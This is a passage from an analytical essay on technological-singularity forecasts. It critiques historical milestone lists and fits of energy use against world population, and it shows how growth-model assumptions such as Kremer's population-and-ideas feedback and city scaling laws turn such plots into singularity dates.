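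Panov's list is a much better test. Korotayev found that Panov and Modis had no sources in common and did not know of each other's work. Panov relied mainly on Russian research, and Modis on English-language sources. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, few of which match closely. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men selected and dated their milestones, and began to take the lists seriously only when the two fits turned out almost identical.

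The agreement between the lists supports Kurzweil's claim that the general shape does not depend on his selection of milestones. It is weaker evidence for a date in the late 2020s, because the lists are most alike in the few centuries that determine the date. Both include printing, the steam engine and a milestone in 1950, and both end in the 1990s. For earlier periods, the lists agree on the curve but not on the events. Korotayev sees this as a sign of a real regularity in evolution, but it could also mean that people tend to space milestones this way whichever events they choose.

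Researchers agree less on the date itself than some have claimed. Nazaretyan writes in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently arrived at a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, did not calculate a singularity date, that the American, Kurzweil, never fitted one to his milestones, and that the Russian, Panov, got 2004. Sergey Grinchenko had calculated 1981 from a similar series. Korotayev told IQ.HSE that a singularity had occurred in 2018 and that another would come in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

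### Memory and expectation

Schmidhuber produces an example of the pattern himself before offering a different explanation for it. He sets the end point at 2040 and measures backward in lifetimes of 80 years. His list starts when modern humans began to spread from Africa, 512 lifetimes before 2040, and each later entry is half as far from 2040 as the one before it. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64 and the first steam engines at four. He allows an error of not much more than 10% for each date.

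The halving is less impressive than it looks because the entries are loosely defined. The entry at eight lifetimes, or 1400, includes the Mongol Empire, the Renaissance, European printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution. The Mongol Empire reached its greatest extent around 1279, which is 19% further from 2040 than 1400 is. With so many events to choose from, a compiler can find something important near almost any date.

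Schmidhuber warns readers that he may have picked out the patterns that suited him, since he was born in 1963 and wanted to see the end point. He imagines a historian in 1525 who notes Western printing around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The historian could conclude that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to intervals that double in length going back in time, which would make events seem to accelerate toward the present in every age.

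This rule would produce a line like Kurzweil's. If each milestone halves the time remaining before the end point, the interval after a milestone is half the time remaining at that milestone, so C is exactly 2. Korotayev's fitted values were 2.05 and 1.89. A real process of repeated halving would give the same result, so the match does not prove that memory is the cause.

Differences in the historical record could have a similar effect. Archaeologists often cannot date early inventions to within a thousand years, so two Stone Age inventions made 50 years apart would probably appear as one entry. Modis lists the transistor and the Internet as separate entries, 45 years apart.

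Historians' better memory of recent events is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. The rise in machine power after 1700 is based on the measured performance of machines, not on how many events historians remember. Stone tools also changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, which is physical evidence that early technology developed slowly. The curve's exact regularity and its end point, shortly after the compiler's own time, are much more doubtful.

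World population can be used for comparison without choosing a list of events, although the population figures are estimates. According to *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, a hyperbola through the data up to 2000 BCE has a singularity around 1107 BCE. The date moves to 39 BCE with data up to 500 BCE, and to 500 CE with data up to 1 CE. It would have stayed the same if population had followed a single hyperbola.

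Expectations can also influence how people judge forecasts. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His logistic trend put the next one around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted AI as the latest milestone and expected the next around 2050–2052. In his 2026 list, he dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before the logistic forecast, and combines it with big data and social media. Someone who preferred the exponential trend could count social media separately and date it to about 2008, which would supply one of the missing milestones.

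Korotayev's hyperbola is just as hard to check. His equation for Modis's list implies further milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, although he did not expect the curve to continue. Whether these milestones occurred depends largely on how someone compiling such a list divides up recent progress in AI.

### Early population and energy figures

On a plot against population, both the date and the horizontal position of an early technology are uncertain. The population ranges below are the lowest and highest figures in the US Census Bureau's summary of published estimates. The energy figures per person come from the geologist Earl Cook's 1971 estimates of 5,000 kilocalories a day for hunters, 12,000 for early farmers and 26,000 for advanced farmers, which include food, fuel and other uses. The last column gives the product of the two ranges.

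| Date | World population | Energy use per person | World energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1–10 million | About 240 W | 0.2–2.4 GW |
| 1 CE | 170–400 million | 580–1,260 W | 100–500 GW |
| 1500 | 425–540 million | 580–1,260 W | 250–680 GW |

The range for 10,000 BCE is probably too narrow, since it uses a single figure for energy per person.

Nobody counted the world's population on any of these dates. For 10,000 BCE, researchers multiply the area that people could have occupied by an assumed density, often one observed among recent hunter-gatherers. For 1 CE, they have some counts, including a Chinese census of 2 CE that recorded nearly 60 million people, but they have to estimate most of the rest. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) criticizes singularity writers for failing to estimate uncertainties, but he gives a single figure of about 150 million for the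 time of Christ, which is below the Census Bureau's whole range.

The slope of the power plot depends even more on the population estimate for 1 CE than on the one for 1800. Between the Roman waterwheel and the waterwheel of 1700, the slope is 1.1 if the starting population is 170 million and 3.3 if it is 400 million.

Plots of total energy have a further problem, because the early energy figures are themselves calculated from population:

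E = e·N

where e is the assumed energy use per person. If a researcher uses the same e for two dates, the slope between them is exactly 1, whatever people actually did. If the population estimate is twice the true value, the energy estimate doubles too, and the point slides along a line of slope 1. The early part of such a plot therefore largely reflects the researcher's assumptions. Any rise in energy use per person is also an assumption unless separate evidence, such as records of fuel or animals, supports it.

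Compilers often fill gaps between population estimates by assuming steady growth, as the steam engine table does for 1712, 1776 and 1835. These interpolated points add no information about population, but they make the series smoother and can raise R².

### A fairer way to choose and date the points

A compiler can reduce these problems by fixing the inclusion rule before plotting. For a power plot, the rule might be to include the most powerful single machine that had run in regular commercial service for at least a year. The date would be the year it reached that mark, and the power figure would come from the same machine. The compiler would also have to decide in advance when several machines count as one source. A milestone chart needs a rule for merging events and a test of importance that does not depend on the gap to the next event.

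Two people who have not seen the curve should then date every item independently, using different sources where possible, and each should give an earliest and a latest plausible date. Modis and Panov give some idea of how far apart the dates might be, since they differ by about 60 years on the steam engine and by 11 million years on the extinction of the dinosaurs.

The compiler should keep these disagreements instead of averaging them, and recalculate the slope or singularity date for each plausible combination of dates and populations. For the steam engine, changing only the date from 1776 to 1835 lowers the slope before the point from 8.5 to 4.3 and raises the slope after it from 6.9 to 12.3, so the curve bends upward there instead of downward.

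## Total energy use plotted against population

Total energy use includes every machine a society runs, not only the largest, and researchers have measured how it changes with population by fitting this power law:

E = a·N^ε

Dividing both sides by the population, N, gives energy use per person:

E/N = a·N^(ε − 1)

The table shows the effect of a doubling of population for values of ε below, at and above 1.

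| ε | Total energy when population doubles | Energy per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | × 1.68 | × 0.84 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.63 | × 3.10 | × 1.55 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

The measured exponent ε for the world is 1.63. Suppose a billion people use 1 TW, or 1 kW each. At that exponent, two billion people would use 3.1 TW, or 1.55 kW each, and four billion would use 9.6 TW, or 2.4 kW each.

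The exponent ε is the growth rate of energy use divided by that of population. If ε is 1.63 and population grows 1% a year, energy use grows 1.63% a year. One percentage point comes from the larger number of people and 0.63 from higher use per person, so population accounts for about 61% of the growth. Calculating a date for a singularity from the exponent also requires a growth model.

Plotting energy use and population against time can hide the rise in energy use per person. Penn State's course page *Global Energy Consumption* shows energy on one vertical axis, from 0 to 500 exajoules, and population on another, from 0.8 to 6.8 billion. The two curves match closely, even though energy use per person has roughly tripled since 1900. On a log-log plot of energy use against population, that rise would appear as a slope above 1.

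### Exponents for the world and three countries

DeLong and Burger made the most direct measurements of ε. Their data cover Sweden from 1800 to 2000, England and Wales from 1560 to 2000, and the United States from 1790 to 2012. For the world, they combined several sources. They took natural logarithms of both quantities, which turns the power law into a straight line:

ln E = ln a + ε·ln N

They then used ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. The slope of that line is ε.

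| Population | ε | 95% confidence interval | R² | Total energy when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.63 | 1.57–1.69 | 0.98 | × 3.1 |
| United States | 1.42 | 1.39–1.45 | 0.99 | × 2.7 |
| Sweden | 2.09 | 1.98–2.20 | 0.88 | × 4.3 |
| England and Wales | 1.90 | 1.88–1.92 | 0.99 | × 3.7 |

All four exponents are clearly above 1, so energy use per person rose along with population. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats each year as an independent observation, while energy use is usually close to the previous year's. The United States expanded its territory during the period, although DeLong and Burger expected this to matter little after about 1850.

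A single exponent also hides large changes over time. DeLong and Burger tracked these changes by fitting a separate line to each run of 19 consecutive measurements, moving forward one measurement at a time, and then smoothing the slopes. Shorter runs exaggerated the fluctuations, and longer ones missed real bends in the curve.

In England and Wales, the average slope was 1.07 before 1780, DeLong and Burger's date for the industrial revolution there, and 1.73 afterwards. In Sweden, it was 0.35 before 1830 and 2.50 afterwards. Energy use per person was therefore nearly constant in England and Wales before industrialization, while in Sweden it fell as population grew. DeLong and Burger suggest that England developed its industrial technologies gradually, whereas Sweden may have adopted them together, later and more quickly. Firewood and muscle supplied most of Sweden's energy until after 1900.

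The whole-period exponent for England and Wales, 1.90, is higher than both averages of its window exponents. This is possible because the averages weight every window equally, while the whole-period fit depends most on the years when population was far from its mean.

The change in Sweden is large enough that a real shift is likely, but the statistical test is weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. DeLong and Burger report p-values below 0.001 for both countries. Their test counted each 19-year window as a separate observation, although consecutive windows share 18 years.

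Exponents measured over short periods are also unstable when population hardly changes. If population grows 0.2% a year, a 1% annual rise in energy use gives an exponent of 5, and a 1% annual fall gives −5. The exponent for England and Wales dropped below zero at times, and the exponents of all three countries fell during the oil crises of the 1970s. These falls reflect real disruptions in energy supply, but slow population growth can greatly exaggerate them.

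The world exponent fell from a little over 2 in the 1960s to about 1 in the 1980s. Energy use had been growing about twice as fast as population, and by the 1980s the two were growing at about the same rate. World population grew by more than 1.5% a year throughout that period, so dividing by a small population growth rate cannot explain the fall.

DeLong and Burger interpret exponents above 1 as support for a positive feedback, in which a larger population finds ways to obtain more energy per person and can then grow further. The exponents are consistent with this feedback, but they would also be above 1 if technology raised energy use for reasons unrelated to population. DeLong and Burger also acknowledge that fertility has fallen as energy use and wealth have risen, which weakens the feedback.

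### Why comparing countries gives a lower exponent

An exponent can also come from comparing many countries at a single date. DeLong and Burger cite a value of 0.75, which Marcus Hamilton and colleagues published in 2012. At that value, a country with ten times the population of another would use 5.6 times as much energy, or 44% less per person.

An example with two countries shows why this does not contradict the historical exponents. Country A has 10 million people and uses 20 GW, and country B has 100 million people and uses 100 GW. The slope between them is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. A century later, both have doubled their population and quadrupled their energy use. The slope between the countries is still 0.70, but the slope for each country over time is 2.

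The two measurements differ because a comparison at one date holds the date fixed, while a country's history includes everything that changed as its population grew. If b is the cross-country exponent and the constant a rises over time in every country, the historical exponent is

ε = b + (growth rate of a) / (growth rate of N)

If b is 0.75 and population grows 1% per year, a historical exponent of 1.63 requires a to rise by 0.88% per year. New fuels, new machines and rising incomes could contribute to that increase. The historical exponent combines their effects with that of population size, and the fit cannot separate them.

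The cross-country exponent depends on which countries happen to be large. Visualizing Energy's *Does population growth drive energy use?* reports that Qatar and the Philippines use about the same amount of energy, although the Philippines has 38 times as many people. Canada uses 167 times as much as Uganda, which has a similar population. Income, climate and industry matter far more than population in these comparisons.

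DeLong, Burger and Hamilton (2010), in *Current Demographics Suggest Future Energy Supplies Will Be Inadequate to Slow Human Population Growth*, found that populations grew more slowly in countries with higher energy use per person, with growth reaching zero at about 13 kW. They put average use per person in 2007 at 7.2 kW in developed countries and 0.47 kW in developing ones. Both figures may be too low, because they imply a world average of only about 1.7 kW, but the gap between the two groups was certainly large.

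Faster population growth in low-energy countries can lower the world exponent even if energy use per person stays the same in every country. If one billion people use 6 kW each and four billion use 1 kW each, the total is 10 TW. If the low-energy group then doubles while the high-energy group stays the same size, nine billion people use 14 TW, and the exponent is 0.57. The world exponent can therefore be near 1 even when energy use per person is rising in both groups.

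Using either exponent in place of the other gives badly wrong answers. With an exponent of 1.63, the Philippines would use nearly 400 times as much energy as Qatar. World population grew about sixfold between 1800 and 2000, so with an exponent of 0.75, energy use would have grown fourfold. It grew thirtyfold, according to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*. A plot of historical energy use needs the historical exponent, which applies only to the period and population it was derived from.

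### Carbon dioxide as a substitute for energy

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, compared population with the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere instead of energy use. His CO2 data come from Antarctic ice cores up to 1958 and from measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii after that. From 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line:

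CO2 = 264 + 17.7·N

with CO2 in parts per million (ppm) and N in billions of people. Each additional billion people therefore went with an extra 17.7 ppm. Before 1700, the concentration varied between about 250 and 285 ppm with no clear relation to population.

The relation stopped holding after 2000. For the 2023 population of 8.06 billion, the line gives 407 ppm, while Yakovenko's fit to the CO2 data over time gives about 422 ppm. He explains that population growth slowed while CO2 kept accumulating, because emitted CO2 stays in the atmosphere for 300 to 1,000 years.

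CO2 concentration is a poor substitute for annual energy use because it reflects emissions over many years and can keep rising even if energy use is constant or falling. If population and energy use both stayed constant, the points could still move straight up the CO2 axis, even though energy use per person had not changed. The break after 2000 is therefore not evidence that each person began to use more energy.

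The straight part of the plot is just as hard to interpret. If the CO2 above 264 ppm is proportional to population, its yearly increase is proportional to the number of people added that year:

d(CO2)/dt = 17.7·dN/dt

During exponential growth, dN/dt is proportional to N, so the yearly increase in CO2 doubles when population doubles. During hyperbolic growth, dN/dt is proportional to N², so the yearly increase quadruples. If energy use followed the yearly increase in CO2, the same straight line would correspond to an ε of 1 for exponential growth and 2 for hyperbolic growth.

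Energy use does not follow CO2 emissions that closely, however, because fuels differ in how much they emit. In 1800, firewood and other biomass supplied 298 of the 305 million tonnes of oil equivalent that people used, according to Encyclopédie de l'énergie. Burning wood adds little CO2 over the long run if the forest grows back, so a CO2 plot misses most of the energy used at that time. It also misses nearly all nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar power. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) attributes 35.8 billion of the 41 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2025 to energy, so about 13% came from sources unrelated to energy use.

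*Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* also plots 1/CO2 against time and finds three successive straight lines, the last 22 times as steep as the first. It concludes that growth has repeatedly accelerated. Part of the steepening comes from including the CO2 already in the atmosphere before industrialization. If the human contribution follows a single hyperbola on top of a constant 264 ppm, 1/CO2 still bends downward, so the three lines do not need three separate causes.

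### Biomass and the counting of electricity

Leaving out traditional biomass raises the historical exponent considerably. The table below uses world energy totals from Encyclopédie de l'énergie, with populations of 1 billion in 1800 and 1.6 billion in 1900, and United Nations population estimates from 1950 onward. Each exponent is based on only the first and last years of the period. The last column gives energy use at the end of the period as average power.

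| Period | ε, all energy | ε, without biomass | Energy per person at end, including biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 0.9 kW |
| 1900–1950 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 kW |
| 1950–1960 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 kW |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 kW |
| 1970–1980 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 kW |
| 1980–1990 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 kW |
| 1990–2000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 kW |
| 1800–2000 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 kW |

Without biomass, the series starts at only 7 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1800, all of it coal, and its growth looks enormous. Much of that growth was a switch from wood to coal, which a plot of fossil fuels alone would show as new energy use. The steepest part of such a curve is therefore partly a result of leaving out biomass.

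Including biomass also makes the data less reliable, because the early figures are rough. For Africa and Latin America, *Encyclopédie de l'énergie* multiplied population by an assumed consumption per person, which builds part of the relation between energy and population into the data. Other estimates can differ substantially. Dyrehaugen's *Energy Demand* reproduces figures of 0.8 kW per person in 1900 and 1.3 kW in 1950, which give an exponent of 2.1 for that half-century instead of 1.5.

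The fall after 1970 does not depend on biomass, since both columns drop from above 2 to below 1. It agrees with the fall DeLong and Burger found, and is probably the most reliable feature of the plot, because the data are much better for this period than for the nineteenth century.

The treatment of electricity matters more for recent decades. Under the older "substitution method", statisticians counted solar, wind and hydroelectric power as the amount of fossil fuel that would have produced the same electricity. According to the statistics site Our World in Data, this method counted 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity as 250 terawatt-hours of primary energy. The Energy Institute now counts the same electricity as 100 terawatt-hours.

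Such choices can change the exponent. Encyclopédie de l'énergie and the World Energy Council's series have almost the same world total for 1960, but the Council's total for 2000 is 16% higher, largely because it converts electricity differently. The exponent for 1960 to 2000 is 1.4 with the Encyclopédie's series and 1.6 with the Council's.

The effect on current figures is smaller but growing. Solar power produced nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and wind produced almost as much. Counting both by the old method would add about 29 exajoules, or 5%, to the world total. Combining a 2000 figure from the old method with a 2025 figure from the new one would make the exponent at least 0.15 too low. Energy use per person could then appear to level off simply because the definition had changed.

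### The plot since 2000

The Energy Institute puts total energy use in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 TW. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations population estimate of 8.23 billion, which makes the average 2.3 kW per person. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports a higher total of 655 exajoules from the International Energy Agency (IEA), or 2.5 kW per person. The IEA counts firewood and other solid biomass more fully, which probably explains much of the difference.

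Uncertainty about population matters much less here. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026, compared with 8.3 billion in the United Nations figures. The difference changes energy use per person by only about 1%.

The Energy Institute reports that energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years. Population grew about 3.3-fold between 1950 and 2025, so energy demand grew on average as population to the power of about 1.5. DeLong and Burger measured a slightly higher exponent, 1.63, over a different period.

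The curves in *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* allow an estimate for the most recent decades. The preprint, by the ecologist Mauricio Lima, fits global power from 1980 to 2020 and population from 1990 to 2020 with these logistic curves:

P(t) = 38.8 / (1 + e^((2017.5 − t)/32.63))

N(t) = 12.11 / (1 + e^((1999 − t)/34.76))

Here P is in terawatts and N is in billions. Between 2000 and 2020, power on these curves rises from 14.3 to 20.1 TW and population from 6.1 to 7.8 billion. The exponent is therefore about 1.4, and energy use per person rises from 2.3 to 2.6 kW. These values are slightly higher than the Energy Institute's because energy is counted differently in the underlying data.

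So the exponent seems to have risen above 1 again after two decades slightly below it. Penn State describes a similar pattern, in which energy use per person leveled off in the 1980s and 1990s and then rose. Lima calls the whole period since 1980 stagnation, because power and population have both grown more slowly than their earlier hyperbolas implied. Both descriptions can be right, since energy use can grow faster than population even as the growth of both slows.

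The fitted curves are less certain than their precise parameters suggest. Lima fitted the population curve's three adjustable parameters to only four points, one per decade. The last point is 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic, when energy demand dropped temporarily. According to Alphacast's *Global Primary Energy Consumption*, an earlier version of the energy data used different sources before and after 1965 and assumed that traditional biomass stayed level after 2015. The change of source is close to Lima's break in the 1970s but is unlikely to have caused it, because the separate series from Encyclopédie de l'énergie slows at about the same time.

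Lima's fits for the earlier period also suggest that no single exponent describes the relation between power and population. The fitted singularity dates are 1987 for power and 2018 for population, but an exact power law would require both to become infinite at the same date. Dividing the growth rate of power by that of population gives an exponent of about 1.8 in 1800 and 3.1 in 1970.

*Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* argues that power drives population. In its preferred model, each additional terawatt raises the population ceiling by about 455 million people, and faster growth in power speeds up population growth. This model did much better than the five alternatives, but all six assumed that power affects population, and none tested whether population affects power. The published coefficient for the second effect has the wrong sign for Lima's interpretation, because under the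 equation as printed, faster growth in power would slow population growth.

The latest annual figures suggest that energy use per person is still rising. The Energy Institute reports that energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025, while the IEA estimates that demand grew 1.3%, down from 2% in 2024. Population is growing at about 0.8% a year, so the exponent for 2025 was about 2.0 on the first estimate and 1.6 on the second. One year is too short to establish a trend, particularly as the IEA attributes part of the 2025 slowdown to milder temperatures, which reduced demand for cooling.

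## How a curve without dates is turned into a date

The exponent ε is only a ratio of two growth rates, so a forecaster has to add an assumption about time to get a singularity date from a plot of energy against population. Forecasters usually assume a feedback in which a larger population grows faster, and the date depends much more on the form of that feedback than on the plot.

### One line, three histories

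Suppose that in 1960 three billion people used 4.5 TW, that their number was growing 2% a year, and that energy use has followed E = a·N^ε ever since, with the measured world exponent of 1.63. Population could still take many different paths, including these three:

| Path | Population | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | N = N₀·e^(r₀t) | E = E₀·e^(ε·r₀t) |
| Hyperbolic | N = N₀ / (1 − r₀t) | E = E₀ / (1 − r₀t)^ε |
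| Peaking | N = N₀·e^(r₀t − r₀t²/240) | E = E₀·e^(ε(r₀t − r₀t²/240)) |

Here t is the number of years since 1960 and r₀ is the growth rate in that year. On the peaking path, the growth rate falls steadily from 2% in 1960 to zero in 2080, when population peaks at about 10 billion. The next table shows when each path reaches a given population.

| Population | Energy use | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Peaking |
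|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.5 TW | 1960 | 1960 | 1960 |
| 6 billion | 13.9 TW | 1995 | 1985 | 2002 and 2158 |
| 9 billion | 27 TW | 2015 | 1993 | 2045 and 2115 |
| 12 billion | 43 TW | 2029 | 1997 | Never |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 2010 | Never |

The plot shows only the first two columns, which are the same for every path. On log-log axes, all three paths follow the same straight line with a slope of 1.63. The population that peaks moves up the line until 2080 and then back down it, so its decline adds no separate line to the plot.

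The slope would also be the same if energy use and population both grew ten times as fast, so a straight line on this plot neither predicts a singularity nor rules one out. The same is true of a bend, which shows only that the ratio has changed.

When points are plotted at equal time intervals, their spacing gives some information about speed. On logarithmic axes, the spacing is constant for exponential growth, widens for hyperbolic growth and narrows as a population approaches its peak. But interpreting the spacing this way relies on the points' dates, and a plot of population against time would show the same thing more clearly.

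### From an exponent to a date

A singularity date requires an equation for growth over time. A common choice is

dN/dt = k·N^(1+δ)

where k and δ are constants. Dividing by N gives the growth rate, r = k·N^δ. A δ of 0 gives exponential growth, and a δ of 1 gives simple hyperbolic growth.

To solve the equation, collect the terms in N on one side and integrate:

1/N^δ = 1/N₀^δ − δ·k·t

Since the starting growth rate r₀ is k·N₀^δ, this becomes

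N = N₀ / (1 − δ·r₀·t)^(1/δ)

For any positive δ, the denominator reaches zero, and population becomes infinite, after

t = 1/(δ·r₀)

years. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the same waiting time for AI that designs its own successors.

Substituting this population into E = a·N^ε gives

E = E₀ / (1 − δ·r₀·t)^(ε/δ)

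Energy use therefore becomes infinite on the same date as population for any positive ε. A larger ε makes energy use rise more steeply but does not make the date earlier. The exponent measured from the plot affects the date only if a further assumption connects it to δ.

One such assumption is that population growth is proportional to energy use per person:

r = c·E/N = c·a·N^(ε−1)

Comparing this with r = k·N^δ gives δ = ε − 1. DeLong and Burger make a similar but less precise connection, associating an ε below 1 with slowing growth, an ε of 1 with exponential growth and an ε above 1 with faster-than-exponential growth. They reason that energy feeds people, delivers water and supports health care, so more energy per person should leave more room for growth. This is a reason to expect growth to rise with energy per person, but not necessarily in exact proportion to it.

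The table shows the dates this assumption produces, starting from 1960 with r₀ at 2%. The national exponents, applied here to world population, show how much the dates depend on the choice of data.

| Exponent | ε | δ | Years after 1960 | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.09 | 1.09 | 46 | 2006 |
| England and Wales | 1.90 | 0.90 | 56 | 2016 |
| World, upper confidence limit | 1.69 | 0.69 | 72 | 2032 |
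| World, best estimate | 1.63 | 0.63 | 79 | 2039 |
| World, lower confidence limit | 1.57 | 0.57 | 88 | 2048 |
| United States | 1.42 | 0.42 | 119 | 2079 |
| Constant energy per person | 1 | 0 | – | Never |
| Comparison between countries | 0.75 | −0.25 | – | Never |

### Why the date is so unstable

The date becomes more sensitive to ε as ε approaches 1. Lowering ε from 1.63 to 1.62 delays the singularity by little more than a year, but lowering it from 1.10 to 1.09 delays it by 56 years, from 2460 to 2516. With all else equal, the world exponent of about 2 measured for the 1960s gives a singularity in 2010, while the exponent of about 1 measured for the 1980s gives no singularity.

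The date depends heavily on the starting year, although every point on a curve with a singularity should lead to the same date. With an ε of 1.63, a start in 1960 gives 2039, while the same calculation from 2025 gives about 2223, because population now grows only about 0.8% a year. The growth rate has fallen since 1960, although the assumption required it to rise. On the curve that starts in 1960, there would have been about 45 billion people in 2025, and the population would have been growing 11% a year.

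The form of the assumption matters as much as the numbers. Johansen and Sornette start from a logistic equation in which the ceiling K, the number of people the Earth can support, rises with population:

dN/dt = r·N·(K − N)

If the ceiling K is proportional to N^δ and stays far above the population N, population grows at a rate proportional to N^(1+δ). Any positive δ, however small, then gives a singularity. But the derivation requires δ to be greater than 1, because with a smaller value population would eventually catch up with the ceiling and stop growing.

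Someone could reasonably assume that the ceiling is proportional to total energy use. Then δ in this equation would equal ε instead of ε − 1, and an exponent of 1.63 would give a singularity in about 1991. Biologists more often write the logistic equation as dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K), where the growth rate can never exceed r, so there is no singularity however fast the ceiling rises. The same plot and the same idea that energy supports people can therefore give 1991, 2039 or no date.

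### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) gives an economic reason for the feedback. The cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use them.

His simplest model has three parts. First, output Y depends on technology A and population N:

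Y = A·N^α

The amount of land is fixed, so α is less than 1 and each additional worker adds less than the last. Second, population immediately adjusts to the size at which income per person equals a fixed level ȳ:

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Third, technology improves at a rate proportional to population, where g is research productivity per person:

(1/A)·dA/dt = g·N

Population and technology therefore reinforce each other, as in the model by Korotayev and colleagues. Combining the equations gives

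(1/N)·dN/dt = g·N/(1 − α)

In Kremer's model, the growth rate is proportional to population, so δ is 1. If the growth rate was 2% a year in 1960, population would become infinite in 2010. Kremer did not forecast this, and he notes that the shift to smaller families prevents it.

This model also shows that a singularity does not require ε > 1. Income per person stays constant, so if energy use were proportional to output, energy use per person would be constant too, and ε would be exactly 1. Assuming δ = ε − 1 would then give no singularity, but Kremer's feedback gives one within 50 years.

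Kremer tested the model with 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. When he gave each period equal weight, population size accounted for 92% of the variation in population growth. The fitted growth rate was 0.524% a year for each billion people. This implies growth of 1.6% in 1960, when the recorded rate was 2.0%, and moves the singularity from 2010 to 2023. In a more flexible fit, his estimates of δ ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. With growth of 2% in 1960, the lowest estimate puts the singularity in 2015 and the highest puts it in 1995.

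The data strongly support a long-run acceleration in population growth, but not a growth rate exactly proportional to population. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It averaged about 270 million between the year 1 and 1600, and the fitted line gives a growth rate of 0.14% for a population of that size, nearly twice the recorded rate. Kremer attributes some of the shortfalls to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

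He also used a natural experiment, which is better evidence that population affects technology. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have been the most advanced when contact resumed around 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
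| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

By Kremer's account, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower of mainland Australia. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 probability that the regions would fall into this order by chance. That calculation treats every order as equally likely, although the regions also differed in climate and soil.

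The experiment gives less support to the equation itself. To reproduce the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa, Kremer needed a feedback more than six times as strong as the one he had estimated from world population. Even then, the model's density for the Americas was 0.056 people per square kilometer, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. He suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality explain part of the gap.

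The weakest assumption is that population immediately grows enough to absorb every improvement in technology, so income per person stays constant. This was a fair approximation for much of history. Jones (1999) notes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that living standards rose very little for thousands of years, despite growing populations and better technology, but that consumption per person then increased dramatically. A model with constant income per person cannot describe the period when energy use per person rose most.

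### Cities that produce more than their share

A second kind of feedback comes from research on cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities within the same country or region and fitted a power law to each quantity:

Y = Y₀·N^β

They attribute values of β above 1, at which larger cities produce or use more per person, to social contact, which spreads ideas faster in larger cities.

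They then assume that a city spends its resources on maintaining its current inhabitants and on adding new ones. If m is the yearly cost of maintaining a person and q is the cost of adding one, then

Y = m·N + q·dN/dt

and therefore

dN/dt = (Y₀/q)·N^β − (m/q)·N

With β below 1, the city grows to a fixed size and stops. With β equal to 1, it can grow exponentially. With β above 1, a city that starts above a critical size grows to infinite size in finite time, and a smaller one shrinks. When maintenance requirements are negligible, δ is β − 1.

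The next table applies several of their exponents to a population that starts with 2% growth. It leaves out maintenance costs. Including these costs, using their estimate of roughly 20 years for the ratio of q to m, would make the waiting times about half as long.

| Quantity | β | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 185 |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 | 333 |
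| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 417 |
| Total electricity use, Germany | 1.07 | 714 |
| Household electricity use, Germany | 1.00 | Never |
| Gasoline sales, United States | 0.79 | Never |

The result depends heavily on which quantity represents the resources that support growth, because the equation uses only one exponent, and patents and wages scale differently with population than electricity and fuel do. Of these, total electricity use is closest to what an energy plot shows on its vertical axis, and its exponent gives a far longer wait until the singularity than the historical world exponent does.

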